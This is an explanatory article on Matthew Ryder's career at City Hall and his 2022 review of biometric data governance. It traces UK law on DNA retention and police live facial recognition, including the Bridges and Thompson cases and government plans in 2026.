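Before he joined City Hall, Ryder had chaired the Black Cultural Archives, a Brixton institution that collects the history of Black people in Britain. He had also sat on a working party on deaths in custody in 2014.

Ryder was also on the panel for the Lammy Review when Khan appointed him. David Cameron had asked the Labour MP David Lammy to examine how the criminal justice system in England and Wales treated people from ethnic minorities, who made up 14 per cent of the population and 25 per cent of prisoners. In September 2017, Lammy reported that juries convicted defendants at similar rates whatever their ethnicity, but that other parts of the system produced disparities nobody had adequately explained. His central recommendation, "explain or reform", was that an agency should change what it does if it cannot give an evidence-based explanation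 for a racial disparity. The conclusions were Lammy's, and Ryder's contribution can't be identified from them.

*All of us* committed City Hall to coordinating London's response. It quoted Lammy's figures, which showed that 51 per cent of British-born people from ethnic minorities and 35 per cent of British-born white people thought the system discriminated against particular groups. The Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime, under another deputy mayor, Sophie Linden, was given the job of bringing the police, prosecutors and probation service together. Her portfolio, rather than Ryder's, therefore covered the Metropolitan Police when it tried live facial recognition, software that compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2017.

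Ryder's essay with Lyall is a better guide to his politics than his submissions in court. They called on the government to end its "hostile environment" policy, which required landlords, banks and others to check people's immigration status. They also wanted the government to let asylum seekers work after six months and to reverse its cuts to English teaching. More unusually, they proposed that a citizens' jury consider three important policy questions each year. They thought people who make decisions together are more likely to trust one another.

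### Departure

Ryder left City Hall on 9 November 2018, less than eight months after the strategy's launch. He said in the Mayor of London's announcement that he had never intended to give up the law permanently and that, after two years, it felt right to return to it full time. Debbie Weekes-Bernard, who had led research on race and poverty at the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, succeeded him later that month.

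Weekes-Bernard inherited much of the strategy's practical work. City Hall commissioned the Design Lab in 2019, according to the Design Council, and published a guide to measuring integration in 2021. The Mayor of London's *MD2798 Communities and Social Policy Expenditure for Recovery* sought money to continue the Workforce Integration Network in 2021-22. Khan has remained mayor through two further elections, and Weekes-Bernard was still a deputy mayor in 2026.

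## Leading the biometrics review for the Ada Lovelace Institute

The Ada Lovelace Institute appointed Ryder to lead the review in January 2020, fourteen months after he returned to full-time practice. In July 2019 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had called for an independent review of how biometric data should be used and kept, and for a halt to live facial recognition (LFR) until there was a legal framework for it. Ryder explained in *The Ryder Review* (2022) that the Institute took up the committee's call itself after the government had not responded for six months.

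The government eventually replied to the committee in March 2021. It said there was "already a comprehensive legal framework", according to Computer Weekly's *Urgent need for new laws to govern biometrics, legal review finds*. Five months earlier, two ministers had told Ryder that they needed to introduce one.

The Institute chose Ryder for his legal work. Its director, Carly Kind, cited his experience in "technology, human rights and national security", according to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute to review governance of biometric data*. The article mentions his role as deputy mayor only as a former post.

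Ryder led a team of four. The others were Jessica Jones, a barrister at Matrix, Samuel Rowe, a pupil barrister, and Javier Ruiz, a consultant on data ethics. None was a computer scientist, so they relied for technical help on an advisory board of seven, whose fields included genetics, internet law and criminology. The plan was to hold two public evidence sessions in spring 2020 and publish that October. The pandemic delayed the work, and the team instead interviewed people remotely between September 2020 and February 2021. The Institute published the Review on 29 June 2022, twenty months late.

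Ryder counts 24 interviewees, though his list has 25 names. They included two ministers, three serving commissioners or regulators, officers from the Metropolitan and West Midlands forces, and the campaign groups Liberty and Big Brother Watch. No one on the list came from South Wales Police, whose use of LFR had led to the main court case, or from a company that sells or uses the technology. Ryder had hoped to give the private sector equal attention, but companies were less willing to take part and the other witnesses knew less about it, so the Review is mostly about the police.

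### The "wrong turn" of 2001

Ryder's central argument is historical. He thought English law had already made one serious mistake over biometric data and was close to making another.

In 1998 the police took a DNA sample from a man accused of burglary. They should have destroyed it after his acquittal, but they kept it by mistake, and it linked him to a rape. The trial judge excluded the evidence, and the man was not convicted until 2013, after Parliament had relaxed the rule against trying someone twice for the same crime. Parliament first responded in 2001 by letting the police keep DNA and fingerprints almost indefinitely, even from people who had never been convicted. Within a few years Britain had the world's largest DNA database. It held the profiles of children and people who had never been charged, and young Black men were heavily overrepresented.

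Two people from Sheffield challenged the policy. Police had arrested a boy known as S for attempted robbery when he was 11, and Michael Marper's partner had accused him of harassment. A court acquitted S, and prosecutors dropped the case against Marper. In 2004 the Law Lords ruled against both, and most of them doubted that keeping the data interfered with private life. But in *S and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously held that it was a disproportionate interference with private life, because the police could keep the data indefinitely, whatever the person's age or the seriousness of the alleged offence.

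Parliament corrected the law in the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. The police must now normally destroy a DNA sample once they have derived a profile from it. If they charge someone with a serious offence but no conviction follows, they can generally keep the profile for three years, or five with a judge's approval. The Act also created a Biometrics Commissioner and a Surveillance Camera Commissioner. But its new time limits for keeping biometric data covered DNA and fingerprints, not photographs of faces.

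Ryder feared that LFR would follow the same course as the DNA database, with the police adopting a useful tool and the law taking a decade to catch up. The database kept people's data for years, whereas police LFR systems immediately delete the data of anyone who does not match the watchlist. But the police usually had to arrest someone before they could take DNA, and LFR scans everyone who walks past. The comparison is therefore better as a warning about how Parliament makes law than as a guide to how intrusive LFR is.

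### What the court decided in *Bridges*

LFR software turns each face into a set of measurements and scores its similarity to the faces on a watchlist. If a score passes a threshold, the system alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person. A lower threshold catches more wanted people but also produces more false matches. Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to criminals when the American Civil Liberties Union tested it with the threshold below the recommended level.

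South Wales Police began trying LFR in 2017. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, complained that its cameras had scanned him while he was shopping in Cardiff and again at a protest. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on three grounds:

- the force's use of LFR failed the legality test, because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras;
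- its data protection impact assessment was inadequate;
- it had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as its equality duty required.

The court rejected his argument that the scans were disproportionate.

Ryder's team asked every witness about the judgment and was surprised to find that some, including government ministers, thought the court had declared the force's use of LFR lawful. The team traced this to two errors. Some witnesses saw that the court accepted the police's common-law power to use LFR, and assumed that using it was therefore lawful. But officers also have a power of arrest, and an arrest without reasonable grounds is still unlawful. Other witnesses thought the force had acted lawfully because it had not "broken" any particular law, but the lack of adequate rules was what made its use of LFR unlawful.

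Ryder was right about the result, and it matters that the responsible ministers were wrong about it. But he read too much into the case. He cited it to support a moratorium and wrote that, for now, nobody could use LFR in a way compatible with people's rights. The court had ruled only on one force's early trials. It also treated the force's own policies as part of the legal framework, so another force might pass the legality test by writing better policies, without a new Act.

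### Classification and metadata

Biometric systems can also sort people without identifying them. An employer might use software to score job applicants' faces and voices for enthusiasm, or a border agency might use it to look for signs of lying. UK data protection law gives biometric data its strongest protection only when the purpose is to identify someone uniquely. A shop that scans faces to guess customers' moods may therefore not have to meet the stricter conditions that apply when it scans them to recognise a banned customer.

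Ryder compared this to the law on communications metadata (who contacted whom, when and from where). Lawmakers had assumed metadata needed far less protection than the content of messages. He called this another "legislative wrong turn" and cited the Strasbourg judgment in the GCHQ litigation, in which he had acted.

In both cases the law grants protection according to the type of data or its purpose, even though data that falls outside that protection may affect people just as seriously. The dangers differ somewhat. Metadata is intrusive because it accurately reveals so much about people's lives, whereas software that claims to detect enthusiasm or deceit in job applicants may be wrong. Applicants can lose jobs because of such errors, which is still a good reason to regulate the software. Few of the witnesses had thought about classification, so this part of the Review relies more on the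 team's own analysis than on the interviews.

### The ten recommendations

Ryder's recommendations fall into six groups:

- A new Act should cover both identification and classification, by companies as well as public bodies. Before even testing a system on the public, an organisation would have to publish equality and privacy assessments and consider whether the system was accurate, necessary and proportionate. Existing duties under human rights, equality and data protection law would continue.
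- Binding codes of practice should set detailed rules for particular sectors and technologies, beginning with LFR. In Scotland, the Biometrics Commissioner can order the police to comply with such a code, and disobeying the order is contempt of court. Ryder wanted something similar.
- Everyone, including companies, should suspend LFR until the Act and the code are in place. This would apply to pilots too, since the unlawful deployments in Cardiff had been pilots.
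- Public bodies should have to consult a national ethics board before they use biometric technology on the public. They could reject its advice, but the advice would be public and they would have to publish their reasons within 14 days and before they went ahead.
- Oversight should be simpler and better funded, under a prominent commissioner who could be independent or sit within the Information Commissioner's Office.
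- Researchers should study the private sector's use of biometrics, on which Ryder had too little evidence.

None of the interviewees thought the existing framework was good enough, but they disagreed about the remedy. Lindsey Chiswick of the Metropolitan Police said guidance on live facial recognition would be enough. Chris Todd, a senior West Midlands officer, was more sympathetic to legislation. He said his colleagues had to work case by case with laws that predated the technology. His account fits Ryder's argument that clear rules help organisations to innovate, because their staff no longer have to guess what is lawful.

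Chiswick also opposed compulsory referral to an ethics board. She said the police would want its advice anyway, and a requirement would add "more hoops to jump through". Ryder's team replied that if the police would always ask, requiring them to do so would do them no harm. This only partly answers her objection, because the team wanted the board to see nearly every proposed use by a public body. A force that would gladly consult the board about a new technology might reasonably object to doing so for each routine deployment.

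The ministers, Baroness Williams and Kit Malthouse, pointed to a promise in the Conservatives' 2019 manifesto to let the police use biometrics within "a strict legal framework". They were vaguer about what the framework would contain, and thought that winning the election had given them enough public consent. Ryder disagreed. He saw value in structured consultation, such as a citizens' jury, but wrote that lawmakers could not use presumed public support to avoid their duty to protect people's rights. In January 2022 Malthouse told a House of Lords committee that the courts should test new police technology, because legislation could "stifle innovation". Under that approach, someone like Bridges has to bring a case after the police have scanned him.

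Liberty and Big Brother Watch wanted a permanent ban on LFR. Better accuracy was not their main concern, though the evidence on bias was worrying. Researchers at MIT had found that commercial programs for classifying faces by sex misclassified up to 35 per cent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Deleting the data of people who don't match protects their privacy but makes it harder to check the system for bias afterwards. Liberty argued that removing all such errors would only perfect a surveillance technology. It also thought the Court of Appeal had been wrong to weigh the effect of the scans on Bridges alone instead of on the whole crowd.

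Ryder found the calls for a ban "persuasive" but recommended only a moratorium, because he could not rule out that LFR might be used in a way that respects people's rights under a proper law. His position depends on what that law would contain. If the objection is to scanning whole crowds to find a few people, a code of practice would not remove it.

### Reception

"We're at the beginning of a biometric revolution," Ryder said in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Urgent need for new laws governing biometric technologies* (2022). The Institute published its own policy report, *Countermeasures*, on the same day. The moratorium proposed in *Countermeasures* would have covered only public services, but there it would have applied to any system that identifies or categorises people en masse, not just live facial recognition (LFR).

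Fraser Sampson, who then held both commissioner posts, agreed that the rules needed to be much clearer. So did Baroness Hamwee, who chaired the Lords committee that had questioned Malthouse. In *Commissioner welcomes independent biometrics review in England and Wales*, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, Brian Plastow, called the Review "very insightful", though he had some reason to welcome it because Ryder had praised the Scottish system.

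The government was less interested. A spokesperson told the BBC that the law was already very strict and that ministers would consider the recommendations "in due course" (*New biometrics laws urgently needed, review finds*). On oversight, the government was moving in the opposite direction from the Review. It had given both commissioner posts to one person in 2021, and when the Review went to press, the government was proposing to abolish the office and divide up its work. The bill to do this fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 general election, which Labour won, and the office survived.

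### The law on police facial recognition in late 2026

The police did not suspend LFR. In September 2024 the Metropolitan Police adopted a new policy on it, which Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo challenged in the High Court. Officers had stopped Thompson, a community worker, near London Bridge that February after the software misidentified him as his brother. They threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, had been one of Ryder's interviewees.

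Thompson and Carlo lost in April 2026. According to the High Court's summary of the judgment, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the policy passed the legality test because it filled the gaps found in *Bridges*. The policy allows LFR only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, for protective security, or when intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be at a particular place. It also limits who can go on a watchlist and requires senior officers to authorise each deployment.

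This supports Chiswick's view that the police could meet the legality test without a new Act. But the claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate or that the force had breached its equality duty, so the court did not rule on either. Page (2026), a legal academic, points out in his commentary *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the court also declined to consider permanent cameras. He explains that the force divides London into hexagons and treats those in the top quarter for crime within each policing area as hotspots. This rule is clear enough to satisfy the legality test, but about a quarter of the hexagons will always qualify, however far crime falls. Thompson has said he intends to appeal.

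Between October 2025 and March 2026 the Metropolitan Police tried fixed live facial recognition cameras in Croydon, in south London. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras, which led to 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. In June the force announced that it would install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. Liberty's director, Akiko Hart, told Foot (2026), in *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*, that the police should pause using the technology until there was a law governing it.

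By then the government had accepted that a new legal framework was needed. It consulted the public between December 2025 and February 2026. Its response that November, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), promised an Act covering the police and other public bodies. A single independent body would take over and expand the work of the existing regulators. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published the same day, adds that this body could ask a court to stop a force from using facial recognition. There would also be independent testing for bias and separate legal codes for the police and businesses.

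Much of this resembles what Ryder had recommended four years earlier, but MPs, peers and successive commissioners had asked for similar things, so his influence is hard to judge. The announcement includes neither a suspension of LFR nor compulsory referral to an ethics board. Instead, the government has paid to triple the number of LFR vans. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, called facial recognition the biggest breakthrough in catching criminals "since DNA matching". Ryder had used a similar comparison as a warning. The Home Office also reported that crime in Croydon was 10.5 per cent lower than a year earlier, but without figures for a similar area that had no cameras, this doesn't show that the cameras caused the fall.

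William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan on 17 November. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, how the government would make businesses comply, and whether the new body would have enough money. The answers should come in the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament.

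Until it passes, police LFR depends on common-law powers, general statutes and each force's own policies, much as it did when Ryder began. Meanwhile, the technology is spreading. Privacy International (2026) reported on 27 November that the Metropolitan Police had begun a six-month trial in which 100 officers can use facial recognition on their mobile devices to identify people on the spot.
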